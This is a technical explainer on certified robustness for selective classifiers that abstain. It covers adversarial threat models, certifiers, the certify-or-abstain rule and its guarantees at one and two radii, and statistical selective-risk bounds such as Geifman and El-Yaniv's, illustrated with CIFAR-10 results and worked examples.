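# Certified robustness for selective prediction: what is guaranteed about the answers a model does not withhold

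## Selective prediction, adversarial perturbations and certificates

In selective prediction, a machine learning model may decline to answer. Rabanser (2025), in *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability*, credits the idea's foundations to Chow in 1957 and to El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. The usual purpose is to reduce mistakes by passing hard cases to a person or a slower system, as when a diagnostic model leaves an ambiguous scan to a radiologist. Certified robustness is a separate line of research on proving that no change of a stated kind to an input can alter a model's output. Some classifiers combine the two by answering only when such a proof exists for the input. What can be guaranteed about the answers such a classifier gives when an attacker may have altered the inputs, and which failures remain possible while the guarantee holds?

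### Answering and abstaining

An ordinary classifier, here called the base classifier $F$, gives every input a label. A selective classifier adds a selection rule $g$, which outputs 1 or 0 for each input $x$. The user receives the label $F(x)$, called a served answer, if $g(x) = 1$, and an abstention, written ⊥, if $g(x) = 0$. Under a common rule, the model answers when its confidence exceeds a threshold. *SelectiveNet* (2019) trains the rule together with the classifier. *Globally-Robust Neural Networks* (Leino, Wang and Fredrikson, 2021) lets the model answer only where its label is provably robust.

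Two numbers describe how such a system performs. Coverage is the share of inputs on which the model answers. Selective risk is the error rate among the served answers. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, write them as

$$\text{coverage} = \mathbb{E}[g(x)], \qquad \text{selective risk} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[\ell(F(x), y)\, g(x)]}{\mathbb{E}[g(x)]},$$

where $y$ is the true label and the loss $\ell$ is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. On a test set both come down to counting.

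If a model answers 80 of 100 test inputs and gets 4 of those wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 4/80, or 5%. The share of all inputs that receive a wrong answer is 4%. The 20 withheld inputs don't enter the selective risk. If the base classifier would have mislabelled 8 of them, its error rate without abstention would have been 12%. The selection rule therefore lowers the error rate from 12% on all inputs to 5% on answered inputs, but it also withholds 12 correct answers.

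Tightening the rule usually lowers both risk and coverage further. Geifman and El-Yaniv measured this on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, with a network that was 93.54% accurate when it answered everything. When they set the threshold for a risk of at most 2%, the network answered 84.66% of the held-out images and erred on 1.49% of those. For a target of 1%, coverage fell to 78.56% and the measured risk to 0.92%. Risk and coverage each mean little without the other, because a model that answers only its easiest input can have a selective risk of zero.

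Their method also guarantees, with high probability (99.9% in these experiments), that the true selective risk stays below a computed bound. The guarantee covers the average risk over inputs drawn from the same source as the images used to set the threshold. It does not apply when someone picks or edits inputs to cause errors, because those inputs are not sampled from that source.

### Adversarial examples and threat models

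An adversarial example is an input designed to make a model err. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) note in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, that the change to the original image is often so small that a person still sees the original class while the model classifies it as another. Researchers fooled spam filters this way in 2004 and deep image classifiers about a decade later. Some attacks also work on physical objects. One team fooled a road-sign classifier with black and white stickers, and another misled face recognition with printed eyeglass frames.

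An attacker who has the model's parameters can search for such an input efficiently. The standard method is projected gradient descent (PGD). The attacker computes which small adjustment of each pixel would most increase the model's error and changes the image accordingly. If the result is outside the set of allowed images, he replaces it with the nearest allowed one, and then he repeats the process. An attacker without the parameters can estimate the adjustments by querying the model many times, or he can build the adversarial example on his own model and hope that it also fools the target model.

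The threat model defines what an attacker is allowed to do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides it into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The goal may be any wrong label or one particular wrong label; the defender of a malware detector may care only about malicious files that are classified as benign. A white-box attacker knows the whole model, and a black-box attacker can at most query it. Carlini and colleagues advise defenders to assume the attacker knows how the defence works, following the old security principle that an algorithm won't stay secret. Capabilities cover what the attacker may change and by how much.

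Without these limits, a claim of robustness is either untestable or trivially false, because an attacker who may swap the photograph for a different one always wins. The limits also determine which results one can compare. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI that acts in the physical world, warns against comparing attack success rates when the threat models or the attackers' objectives differ, because the rates then measure different risks.

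For an attacker who tampers with inputs to a finished model, one can write the capability down as a set. Let $x$ be the clean input, before the attacker acts. The perturbation set $U(x)$ contains every received input $x'$ that the attacker can make from it. The best-studied choice is a norm ball, which contains everything within some distance $r$ of $x$:

$$U(x) = \{x' : \|x' - x\| \le r\}.$$

The changes an attacker can make depend on how one measures distance. Subtracting the clean image from the received one, number by number, gives a list of differences. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest difference, ignoring sign. A limit on it caps how much each pixel value can change but lets all of them change at once. The $\ell_2$ norm is straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences. A limit on it caps the overall change, so the attacker can spread the change thinly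 or concentrate most of it on a few pixels. For an image of two pixels, the $\ell_\infty$ ball is a square and the $\ell_2$ ball is a disc.

Real images make the difference larger. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which gives 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1 in steps of 1/255. An $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255, a common benchmark setting, lets each number move by two steps, which a viewer would hardly notice. If all 3,072 move by the full two steps, the $\ell_2$ length of the change is about 0.43. An attacker with an $\ell_2$ budget of 0.43 could instead shift a single number by about 110 steps. A proof for the $\ell_2$ ball of radius 0.44 would therefore also cover the $\ell_\infty$ ball of radius 2/255, but not the other way round, so a radius can be interpreted only together with its norm.

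Norm balls rest on the assumption that a small change in pixel values leaves the true class unchanged, which seems safe at 2/255. They are precise enough to permit proofs, but they are a crude picture of what attackers do, and Carlini and colleagues call the norm-ball threat model "highly limited". They still defend it, because a model that fails against norm-bounded changes will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too, and because a precise set at least permits precise claims.

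### What a certifier computes

A certificate is a proof, computed for one input, that the model's output cannot change under a stated threat model. If each of the image's 3,072 numbers can move up to two steps up or down, each can take five values, and the count of possible images has more than 2,000 digits. A certifier cannot check that many images one at a time, so it has to reason about the whole set at once.

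Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of the field, set the task out as a minimisation. A classifier computes a score $f_i(x)$ for every class $i$ and reports the class with the highest. Say that this is class $j$. For each rival class $i$, look for the point in $U(x)$ where $j$'s lead is smallest:

$$m_i = \min_{x' \in U(x)} \big( f_j(x') - f_i(x') \big).$$

If $m_i$ is above zero for every rival $i$, the model predicts $j$ everywhere in the set. Li and colleagues take $j$ to be the true label, because they evaluate models on labelled test data. In deployment the true label is unknown, so $j$ has to be the model's own prediction, and the proof shows that this prediction is stable but not that it is correct.

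Computing $m_i$ exactly is NP-complete for common networks, meaning that no known method stays fast in all cases as the network grows. Most certifiers therefore compute a lower bound, a number that provably does not exceed $m_i$. Suppose there is one rival class and the true smallest lead is 0.3. A lower bound of 0.1 proves that the input is robust, because it shows that the smallest lead is above zero. A cruder certifier might compute a lower bound of −0.2, which is also valid but below zero, so it must report failure even though the input is robust. If the smallest lead is instead −0.4, an adversarial example exists. Every valid lower bound is then −0.4 or less, so no certifier that uses valid bounds can pass the input.

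A sound certifier never certifies an input that is not robust. Certification therefore proves robustness, but a certifier can fail to certify an input either because the input is not robust or because the bound was too loose to show that it is. Complete certifiers rule out the second possibility by solving the problem exactly, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Other certifiers rely on random sampling, which weakens soundness slightly: they may wrongly certify a non-robust input with a small probability that the user sets in advance, such as 0.1%.

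### Proof against testing by attack

The more familiar way to assess a model's robustness is to attack it and count the inputs on which the attack fails. Unlike a certificate, an attack can prove that the model is not robust at an input but cannot prove that it is. A successful attack produces an adversarial example that anyone can check. If the attack fails, there may be no adversarial example, or the attack may not have been good enough to find one.

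The second possibility has often come true. NIST's taxonomy describes a history of defences that looked strong against weak attackers and were then broken by better attacks. Random trials are even weaker evidence. Carlini and colleagues point out that if a system fails one time in a billion, a million random trials have less than a 0.1% chance of hitting the failure, whereas an attacker searches for it. Researchers call robustness that rests on failed attacks empirical robustness, to distinguish it from certified robustness.

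Both tests can run on the same labelled test set, and together they bracket a quantity that neither measures. Robust accuracy is the share of inputs $x$ for which the model gives the correct label on everything in $U(x)$. Accuracy under attack counts the inputs that the model labels correctly and that the attack failed to break. That includes every truly robust input and possibly some others, so it can only err upwards. Certified accuracy, which Leino and colleagues call verified robust accuracy (VRA), counts the inputs that the model labels correctly and the certifier passes. If the certifier is sound, that figure can only err downwards:

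$$\text{certified accuracy} \;\le\; \text{robust accuracy} \;\le\; \text{accuracy under attack}.$$

*Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) pairs a fast, incomplete certifier with accuracy under attack, which it uses as an upper bound on the accuracy that a complete certifier could certify.

The bracket may be narrow or nearly useless, depending on how the developers trained the model. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, compared pairs of networks with the same architecture. The "teacher" in each pair learned from attacked images, a method known as adversarial training. The "student" learned to imitate the teacher on attacked images and also to keep its outputs easy to bound. Melis and colleagues then ran AutoAttack, a standard battery of strong attacks, and a complete certifier on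 both. For CIFAR-10 under $\ell_\infty$ changes they obtained these figures:

| Radius | Network | Accuracy on clean images | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Teacher | 88.67% | 72.41% | about 0% |
| 2/255 | Student | 79.21% | 68.39% | 65.08% |
| 8/255 | Teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | about 0% |
| 8/255 | Student | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |

At 2/255, the student's robust accuracy is between 65.08% and 68.39%. The gap is the 3.31% of images for which the attack found no adversarial perturbation but the certifier could not prove robustness. The teacher's robust accuracy is between about 0% and 72.41%, a range too wide to be very informative. The lower bound is extrapolated from the first ten images, none of which the certifier verified within its limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

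The last column shows how much robustness can be proved in a reasonable time, not how robust each network is. The teacher may well be the more robust network, and its higher accuracy under attack is some evidence that it is. But a system that withholds every answer without a proof would abstain on practically everything if it were built on the teacher, because so few of the teacher's answers can be proved robust. The student's answers are easier to certify, but it is less accurate on clean images, by more than nine percentage points at the smaller radius and almost twenty at the larger.

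Certified accuracy also describes only the images in the test set, since, as Carlini and colleagues stress, the proofs apply only to the specific examples they cover. A figure of 65.08% is a reasonable forecast of how often the certifier will succeed on similar images, but it does not guarantee anything about the next image. The certifier has to run again on that image, which an attacker may already have changed.

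## What a certificate says about an answer the model gives

### The certify-or-abstain rule

The certify-or-abstain rule runs the certifier on each received input and answers only if the proof succeeds. Whoever deploys the model chooses a radius $r$ in advance. For a received input $x'$, the model then outputs

$$G(x') = \begin{cases} F(x') & \text{if the certifier proves that } F \text{ gives one label to every point within } r \text{ of } x', \\ \bot & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

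The property in the first line is local robustness at radius $r$. It describes the base classifier $F$ at a single input, so $F$ can have it at some images and not others.

Wong and Kolter (2017) gave an early description of this use of a certificate in *Provable defenses against adversarial examples via the convex outer adversarial polytope*. Their certifier takes all the internal values the network could reach under an allowed change and encloses them in a larger convex set, which is easier to search. If the label holds throughout that set, it holds for every allowed change. They pointed out that on previously unseen inputs, the method detects every adversarial example within the radius but may also flag some inputs that haven't been tampered with. Under the certify-or-abstain rule, the model abstains on each flagged input. Leino and colleagues later built the same rule into the network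 by bounding how fast its outputs can change.

The method catches every adversarial example. Suppose an attacker changes a clean input $x$ into $x'$, within distance $r$ of $x$, and the base label changes. The ball of radius $r$ around $x'$ contains $x$, so $F$ gives at least two labels inside that ball. Local robustness therefore fails at $x'$, and a sound certifier cannot certify $x'$.

An abstention is poor evidence that someone has attacked the system, because the rule also flags unattacked inputs. These either lie so close to a decision boundary that $F$ isn't locally robust there, or are robust inputs for which the certifier's bound is too loose. At an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 2/255, the student network of Melis and colleagues would withhold correct answers on 14.13% of the clean test images under the rule, the difference between its clean accuracy (79.21%) and its certified accuracy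 (65.08%). AutoAttack found an adversarial example for most of these images (10.82% of the test set), so abstaining on them reflects a real weakness of the base classifier.

### An attacker whose budget is the certified radius

Suppose the model does answer. The attacker started from some clean input $x$ and moved it by at most $r$, so $\|x' - x\| \le r$. The certifier has proved that $F$ gives one label to everything within $r$ of $x'$. Distance is the same in both directions, which puts $x$ inside that ball, and so $F(x) = F(x')$. The attacker can therefore obtain only two outputs:

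$$\|x' - x\| \le r \quad \Longrightarrow \quad G(x') \in \{F(x), \bot\}.$$

The system never has to find $x$ or guess what it looked like. It is enough that $x$ lies somewhere in the ball.

The argument also assumes nothing about the clean input, which may lie right next to a decision boundary. It doesn't depend on how the attacker found $x'$, so it covers an attacker who knows every parameter of the network and the certifier's code. Repeated attempts on the same clean input don't help the attacker, because each returns $F(x)$ or an abstention.

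An attacker can still influence whether the model answers. If the model would have abstained on the clean input $x$, a small push away from the boundary may be enough to make it answer. The answer will be $F(x)$, the label that the base classifier had already assigned to the clean input. If that label is wrong, the user receives a mistake that the model would have withheld without the attack.

The guarantee applies only if the perturbation budget is at most $r$. The served answer does not show how far the input has been moved, and an input moved further than $r$ can pass the certifier as easily as an unperturbed one.

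### Twice the radius, if the clean input passes too

The protection extends to distance $2r$ for clean inputs at which $F$ is locally robust at radius $r$. Suppose that $F$ is locally robust at this radius at both the clean input $x$ and the received input $x'$, and that the two are at most $2r$ apart. Their midpoint $p = (x + x')/2$ is at most $r$ from each, so local robustness gives $F(x) = F(p) = F(x')$. An attacker with a budget of $2r$ can therefore again obtain only $F(x)$ or an abstention.

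An example with a single number as the input illustrates both results and their limits. Let $F$ report the number's sign, with zero as the decision boundary, and let $r = 1$. The ball around a number $t$ is the interval from $t - 1$ to $t + 1$, and $F$ gives every point in it the same label only if zero lies outside it. If the certifier recognizes every input that meets this condition, the model answers "positive" above 1 and "negative" below −1, and it abstains on inputs from −1 to 1.

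| Clean input | Output without an attack | Budget | Received input can be | Possible outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | positive | 1 | 0.5 to 2.5 | positive, ⊥ |
| 1.5 | positive | 2 | −0.5 to 3.5 | positive, ⊥ |
| 0.5 | ⊥ | 1 | −0.5 to 1.5 | positive, ⊥ |
| 0.5 | ⊥ | 2 | −1.5 to 2.5 | positive, ⊥, negative |

The clean input 1.5 passes the certifier, and a budget of 2 is not enough to make the model answer "negative", because the attacker can push the input only as far as −0.5, where the model abstains. The clean input 0.5 does not pass. It is still safe at budget 1, since the guarantee at budget $r$ does not require the clean input to pass. At budget 2, the attacker can move it to −1.2. The interval around −1.2 runs from −2.2 to −0.2 and is entirely negative, so the certifier passes −1.2 and the model answers "negative". The proof is valid because $F$ is locally robust at −1.2, but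 the clean input is 1.7 away, outside the radius that the proof covers.

The same argument works with points other than the midpoint. If $F$ is locally robust at radius $s$ at the clean input and the certifier uses radius $r$ on the received one, then whenever the two inputs are at most $s + r$ apart, some point between them lies in both balls. A clean input with no margin ($s = 0$) is therefore protected up to $r$, and one with a margin of $r$ is protected up to $2r$. In the example, 1.5 has a margin of just under 1.5 and is safe until the attacker's budget exceeds 2.5, while 0.5 is safe until the budget exceeds 1.5. Protection grows steadily with the clean input's distance from the boundary, and $2r$ is the protection guaranteed for every clean input that passes.

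Leino and colleagues turn this into a property of the whole model, which they call global robustness. A model is globally robust at radius $R$ if it never gives different labels to two inputs within $R$ of each other. A pair also satisfies the condition if the model abstains on either input. They use the same halfway point to prove that a model which answers only where $F$ is locally robust at $R/2$ is globally robust at $R$. On the number line, the band of abstentions from −1 to 1 provides the required gap between the model's "positive" and "negative" answers.

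A classifier that uses more than one label cannot be locally robust at every input, because some inputs lie arbitrarily close to its decision boundary. Allowing the classifier to abstain makes it possible for a robustness property to hold at all inputs. However, a classifier that abstains on everything satisfies such a property trivially, so a claim of global robustness means little without the coverage.

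Global robustness doesn't exclude the attack on 0.5. The definition forbids the model from giving different answers to the two inputs, but it allows the model to abstain on 0.5 and answer "negative" on −1.2. When the model abstains on the original input, there is no earlier answer to contradict, so the definition doesn't determine whether a later answer agrees with $F(x)$, whereas the derivation at budget $r$ does.

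The factor of two also matters when comparing published radii. Leino and colleagues certify their CIFAR-10 model at a local $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255, which makes it globally robust at 72/255. Both figures are correct, but a reader who compares one system's local radius with another's global radius will be off by a factor of two. Tramèr (2022) also uses a halfway point in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* to show that robust detection at one radius and robust classification at half that radius are equivalent apart from computing cost.

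The derivation assumes that a point exists halfway between the two inputs, which is always true under a norm. That point may not be a storable image, because some of its pixel values can fall between two steps of 1/255, so the certifier's proof should cover the whole ball, not only the storable images in it. Certifiers that bound the network's outputs over the ball already do this. With other notions of distance, the doubling can fail. For example, if any two different inputs count as exactly 1 apart, a ball of radius 1/2 contains only its centre. Every input then passes at radius 1/2, but an attacker with a budget of 1 can replace any input with any other.

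### Attackers who can't undo their changes

The derivation at budget $r$ relied on distance being symmetric, so that if the attacker can get from $x$ to $x'$, then $x$ is among the points the certifier checks around $x'$. Many real changes aren't symmetric. For example, someone disguising a malicious program can easily add harmless material to the file, but can't delete the parts that do the damage.

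For such an attacker, the certifier has to check the inputs from which the received one could have come. Blum, Montasser and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting Barely Robust Learners*, define this inverse perturbation set for any perturbation set $U$:

$$U^{-1}(x') = \{x : x' \in U(x)\}.$$

The selective classifier answers with a label only if $F$ gives that label to every member of $U^{-1}(x')$, and abstains otherwise. Whatever clean input $x$ the attacker started from, $x$ belongs to $U^{-1}(x')$, so the attacker can obtain only $F(x)$ or an abstention. For a norm ball of radius $r$, $U^{-1}(x') = U(x')$, and the general rule becomes the certify-or-abstain rule at that radius.

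A small malware detector shows what goes wrong if one checks the other set. Suppose it calls a file malicious when the file has more suspicious features than harmless ones, and benign otherwise. The attacker can add one harmless feature but can't remove anything. For files with two suspicious features, the table compares checking every file the attacker could make from the received file, $U(x')$, with checking every file the received file could have been before the attack, $U^{-1}(x')$.

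| Harmless features in the received file | Base label | Output if one checks $U(x')$ | Output if one checks $U^{-1}(x')$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | malicious | malicious | malicious |
| 1 | malicious | ⊥ | malicious |
| 2 | benign | benign | ⊥ |
| 3 | benign | benign | benign |

The dangerous row is the one with two harmless features, because the attacker may have made this file by adding one feature to a file that the detector labels malicious. The forward check still allows the answer "benign", because adding another harmless feature would not change the label. The inverse check finds the possible original with one harmless feature and abstains. In the row above, the forward check is too strict. It withholds the answer "malicious" because the attacker could still make that file look benign, but the modified file would be checked separately when it was received. The received file with one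 harmless feature can only have come from files that the detector labels malicious, so the answer is safe to give.

The doubling does not carry over to this attacker. For example, the inverse check passes a clean file with one harmless feature as malicious. An attacker who can add two features instead of one can turn it into a file with three, which the inverse check passes as benign. The answers contradict each other, even though the budget is only twice the one the certifier assumed. For a norm ball, two inputs at most $2r$ apart share a possible original, the point halfway between them. Here the possible originals of the clean file have zero or one harmless feature and those of the received file have two or three, so the files share none. A weaker guarantee holds for any perturbation set: two received inputs that could have come from the same clean input never get different answers.

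The example also depends on the cap on additions. If the attacker could add unlimited harmless features, any file with two suspicious features might have started with no harmless ones. The original could always have been malicious, so the detector could never call such a file benign, however many harmless features it contained.

Blum and colleagues use the selective classifier as a component. They train a first classifier, train a second on the examples where an attacker could make the first abstain, and continue in this way. A received input passes through the classifiers in order until one answers. They prove a theorem but report no experiments. If each classifier is robust on only a tenth of the inputs that reach its stage of training, the formula gives about 30 classifiers for a robust accuracy of 90%. The conditions are demanding. In the norm-ball case, each classifier's robustness must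 hold at twice the attacker's radius, and each may mislabel at most 0.5% of the clean inputs at its stage. The theorem also assumes that no allowed change alters an input's true label.

Chaining the classifiers weakens the guarantee about a single answer. An attacker who can make the first classifier abstain sends the input to the second, and perhaps then to the third. The returned label is still one that some classifier in the chain gives to the clean input, but the attacker can influence which one. The proof accounts for this by adding up all the classifiers' error rates, which is why each classifier has to be so accurate.

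### Certificates for test images and for received inputs

Published evaluations mostly report certificates for clean, labelled test images, but the certify-or-abstain rule needs a certificate for each input as it arrives. Wong and Kolter derive both kinds from the same bound, using the true label for test images and the predicted label for incoming inputs.

The two kinds of certificate protect differently, as we can work out for the student network of Melis and colleagues. Suppose first that the network answers everything and no certifier runs in deployment. For 65.08% of the test images, an attacker with a budget of 2/255 cannot change the correct answer. The rest have no guarantee, and the user gets no warning when an answer is wrong. AutoAttack obtained a wrong label on 31.61% of the images, including those the network gets wrong without any attack.

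When the same network uses the certify-or-abstain rule at 2/255, an attacker with that budget can obtain only $F(x)$ or an abstention. A wrong answer is therefore possible only if the base classifier already mislabels the clean image, so no attack within the budget can produce wrong answers on more than the 20.79% of test images that it mislabels. This limit depends only on clean accuracy, so it would hold even if the certifier's bounds were very loose, although the model would then hardly ever answer.

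The drawback is that the attacker can now stop the model from answering, even on images the network would have classified correctly without the rule. In the one-dimensional example, an attacker with a budget of 1 can push the clean input 1.5 down to 0.8. The base classifier still outputs "positive", as it does for every input within 1 of 1.5. But the interval around 0.8 crosses zero, so the model abstains. Whether the rule is worth using depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with no answer.

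The clean certificates become useful again at a budget of 4/255, because they show that the network is correct and locally robust at 2/255 on 65.08% of the test images. By the halfway argument, an attacker with a budget of 4/255 can get only the correct label or an abstention on those images. Tramèr counts a clean input as robust with detection when the model answers it correctly and, on every allowed perturbation of it, either answers correctly or abstains. Certified accuracy at radius $r$ is therefore a lower bound on robust accuracy with detection at radius $2r$, provided the model runs the certifier on each input it receives.

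However, a user who gets an answer can't rely on the larger budget, $2r$, in the same way. The guarantee at budget $r$ holds for every answer, because the proof for $x'$ covers every clean input that an attacker could have changed into $x'$ within that budget. The guarantee at $2r$ also requires the clean input to meet a condition, and the system never sees the clean input. An attacker who can choose the starting image will prefer one that fails the condition, such as the clean input 0.5 in the example.

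### Correctness and the availability of an answer

The prediction $F(x)$ can be wrong even when it is certified for the received input $x$, as Wong and Kolter note. Suppose that in the one-dimensional example the correct label were "positive" only for numbers above 3. The base classifier would still label 2.5 positive, and the interval from 1.5 to 3.5 would still lie entirely above zero, so the model would give a certified wrong answer with no attacker involved. A larger certified radius around 2.5 would only mean that the same wrong answer held over a wider interval.

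A certificate does not guarantee that the model will answer. To be sure that an attacker with budget $r$ cannot force an abstention, we need $F$ to be locally robust at the clean input $x$ at radius $2r$. Every received input within $r$ of $x$ then has its own ball of radius $r$ inside the larger one, where the label is constant. Blum and colleagues prove a version for any perturbation set: their selective classifier answers every perturbation of $x$ with $F(x)$ if $F$ gives one label to all the clean inputs that share a possible perturbation with $x$. In the number-line example with a budget of 1, the clean input must be above 2 or below −2. An attacker can move 2.5 no lower than 1.5, where the model still answers "positive". This assumes that the certifier recognises every robust input. With looser bounds, the model may abstain at 1.5 even though the base classifier is locally robust there.

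## How certificates differ from confidence thresholds and trained selectors

Most selective classifiers use a threshold on a confidence score instead of the certify-or-abstain rule. The score takes almost no compute and works well on natural images. It can also come with a statistical guarantee, which some researchers also call a certificate, but that guarantee does not cover inputs that an attacker has altered.

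### Confidence scores and learned selection rules

The usual score is the highest softmax probability. A network computes a raw score $f_i(x)$ for each class $i$, and the softmax function turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{e^{f_i(x)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(x)}}.$$

Softmax turns raw scores of 4, 1 and 0 into 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017, so a model with a threshold of 0.9 would answer. These numbers look like probabilities but needn't behave like them, since multiplying every raw score by the same positive number changes them without changing any label. Geifman and El-Yaniv point out that selection needs only a sensible ranking of the inputs. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they found that when the model answered 60% of the inputs, 10% of its answers were wrong with a softmax threshold and more than 20% with Monte Carlo dropout, a slower method that runs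 the network many times with random units switched off and measures how much the outputs vary.

With only two classes, a softmax probability above 0.9 means that the winning class leads by more than $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, in raw score. The threshold rule therefore checks the size of the lead at the received input $x'$, whereas a certifier checks whether the lead stays above zero everywhere within $r$ of $x'$. Whether a lead of 2.2 does so depends on how fast the scores change around $x'$, which the softmax probability at $x'$ does not measure. If they change fast, the lead can vanish within a distance of 2/255.

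A network can also learn when to abstain. *SelectiveNet* attaches three outputs to one shared network. One predicts the label, and another, the selection head, produces a number $g(x)$ between 0 and 1. The model answers if this number is above 0.5. Training adjusts both to minimise

$$\hat{r}(F, g) + 32 \max\big(0,\; c - \hat{\phi}(g)\big)^2,$$

where $\hat{r}$ is the selective risk on the training data, $\hat{\phi}$ is the coverage and $c$ is the coverage the developer wants. Without the second term, the network could reach a low risk by answering hardly anything. If $c$ is 0.8 and coverage drops to 0.7, the term adds a penalty of 0.32. The remaining output exists only during training, where it has to label every image. Without it, the network would concentrate on part of the training data too early and overfit to the wrong part.

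Coverage on new images can still miss the target. A CIFAR-10 network trained for 75% coverage answered 80.17% of the test images. The correction is to run the network on a set of unlabelled images and replace the threshold of 0.5 with one that $g(x)$ falls below on a quarter of them. After this correction, *SelectiveNet* had an error rate of 0.86% among its answers at 80% coverage, compared with 1.05% for a softmax threshold on a similar network. At 70% coverage, the rates were 0.32% and 0.42%. With 5,000 unlabelled images, the corrected coverage is guaranteed to be within 2.8 percentage points of the target with 99.9% probability, but there is no such guarantee for the error rate.

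### The guaranteed-risk procedure

The bound on selective risk from Geifman and El-Yaniv works for any score, whether softmax or learned. Their method takes a finished classifier, a target risk, a permitted failure probability $\delta$, and a calibration sample of $m$ labelled inputs that played no part in training. The procedure searches for the lowest threshold that meets the target:

1. Sort the calibration inputs by score, and use the score of the middle one as the first threshold.
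2. Count the inputs that score at or above the threshold ($n$) and the mistakes the classifier makes on them ($e$).
3. Compute an upper bound $b$ on the true error rate by solving
$$\sum_{j=0}^{e} \binom{n}{j} b^j (1-b)^{n-j} = \frac{\delta}{k}, \qquad k = \lceil \log_2 m \rceil.$$
4. If $b$ is below the target, lower the threshold so that the model answers more; otherwise raise it. Halve the search range each time, and stop after $k$ rounds with the last threshold and its bound.

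The left side of the equation is the probability of seeing $e$ or fewer mistakes in $n$ answers if the true error rate were $b$. For a single threshold with 1,000 answers, 10 mistakes and a failure probability of 0.1%, the measured error rate is 1%, but the bound is about 2.4%, because a classifier with a true error rate just below 2.4% could still make so few mistakes by chance. The search tries several thresholds, any of which might have a low measured error rate by chance, so each gets only a share $\delta/k$ of the failure probability. For 5,000 calibration inputs, $k$ is 13.

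The theorem behind the procedure states that

$$\Pr_{S}\big[\, R(F, g) \le b \,\big] \ge 1 - \delta.$$

Here $S$ is the calibration sample and $R(F, g)$ is the selective risk on new inputs from the same distribution. The probability is over the random draw of $S$. If one repeated the procedure with fresh samples, the bound would fall below the true risk in at most a fraction $\delta$ of runs. The result holds for any score, but a score that ranks inputs badly can leave the bound far above the target.

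The published CIFAR-10 bounds seem too small for this formula. For a target error rate of 1%, Geifman and El-Yaniv report that the model answered 78.22% of roughly 5,000 calibration images and got 0.79% of those wrong, or about 31 mistakes in 3,911 answers. They give a bound of 0.99% at 99.9% confidence. With these counts, the formula gives a bound of about 1.3% for a single threshold and about 1.5% when 13 thresholds share the failure probability. The theorem is unaffected, but the experiments support a slightly weaker guarantee than the table suggests.

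### Why a bound on average error gives no robustness

Even a correctly computed bound on selective risk limits only the average error rate. With a bound of 2%, a system that gives a million answers can be expected to get up to 20,000 of them wrong. That may be acceptable when the mistakes are spread over ordinary use, but an attacker may need only one, and he might not have to alter an image to get it. Neither the bound nor a robustness certificate prevents him from trying his own photographs until the model confidently mislabels one, and then submitting that photograph whenever he likes.

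The bound also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration sample. Two classifiers could give identical outputs on every natural photograph, yet one might label slightly altered photographs correctly while the other gives them confident wrong labels. If the calibration sample contains only natural photographs, the procedure returns the same threshold and bound for both classifiers, because it uses only their scores and mistakes on that sample. Calibrating on attacked images would help only against the attack that produced them, because a different attack produces a different distribution.

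Finally, the score is a function of the received image. An attacker with the model's parameters can compute how each pixel affects the confidence as easily as how it affects the label. An adversarial example that barely crosses the decision boundary will usually have low confidence, and a threshold will reject it. But the attacker can keep changing the image until its confidence passes the threshold, which in the two-class case means raising the wrong class's lead from 0 to 2.2. Against *SelectiveNet*, the attacker looks for an image that gets a wrong label and a selection score above 0.5.

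An attacker can also search for perturbed images that pass a certifier, but if the clean input is within the certified radius of such an image, the model gives both the same label. A high softmax probability on the perturbed image does not guarantee this.

### Statistical bounds called certificates

Two papers from 2026 use the word "certificate" for bounds on average error. *Available Guardrails* (Priye, Wang and colleagues, 2026) certifies the error rate separately for each "reporting unit", such as one tool an AI agent can call or one subgroup of patients. It uses the same binomial bound and divides the failure probability among the units. With high probability over the calibration sample, every certified unit has a selective risk below the target.

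The main concern is how often there is enough data to issue a certificate. Suppose the target is an error rate of at most 10%, the true rate is 5%, and the overall failure probability is 5%. A single unit needs 179 answered calibration examples for an 80% chance of a certificate. With fifty units, each needs 450. If the true error rate is 9%, each of the fifty needs 13,407, because 9% is hard to distinguish from 10%.

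*A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (Yu and Liu, 2026) gives an upper limit on selective risk and lower limits on coverage and utility, which is the value of the answers minus the cost of abstaining. All three limits hold together with probability at least $1-\delta$, even though the procedure picks the best of $m$ candidate settings using the same data. If no setting qualifies, it reports that the task is infeasible. The procedure needs at least $32\ln(32m/\delta)/\pi_{\min}$ certification examples, where $\pi_{\min}$ is the lowest acceptable coverage. For 35 settings, a minimum coverage of 10% and 95% confidence, that is about 3,200 examples.

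Both guarantees assume that the calibration examples are independent draws from the distribution the system will face. Yu and Liu explicitly make no theoretical claim about other distributions. Priye and colleagues tested what happens when the distribution changes without an attacker. They calibrated a system that sorts user requests by intent, aiming for 90% precision among its answers, and then raised the share of requests that fit none of the known intents to 30%. Precision fell to 75.3%. Reweighting the old data using exact knowledge of the new mix raised precision to 93.5% but reduced coverage to 45.5%. In another experiment, they changed how often the system's answers were correct without changing the inputs. Reweighting the inputs cannot correct for that, so the system needed new labels.

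A selection rule can have a statistical certificate without a robustness certificate. The statistical certificate applies to the rule and a distribution, while a robustness certificate applies to one input and the changes an attacker may have made to it.

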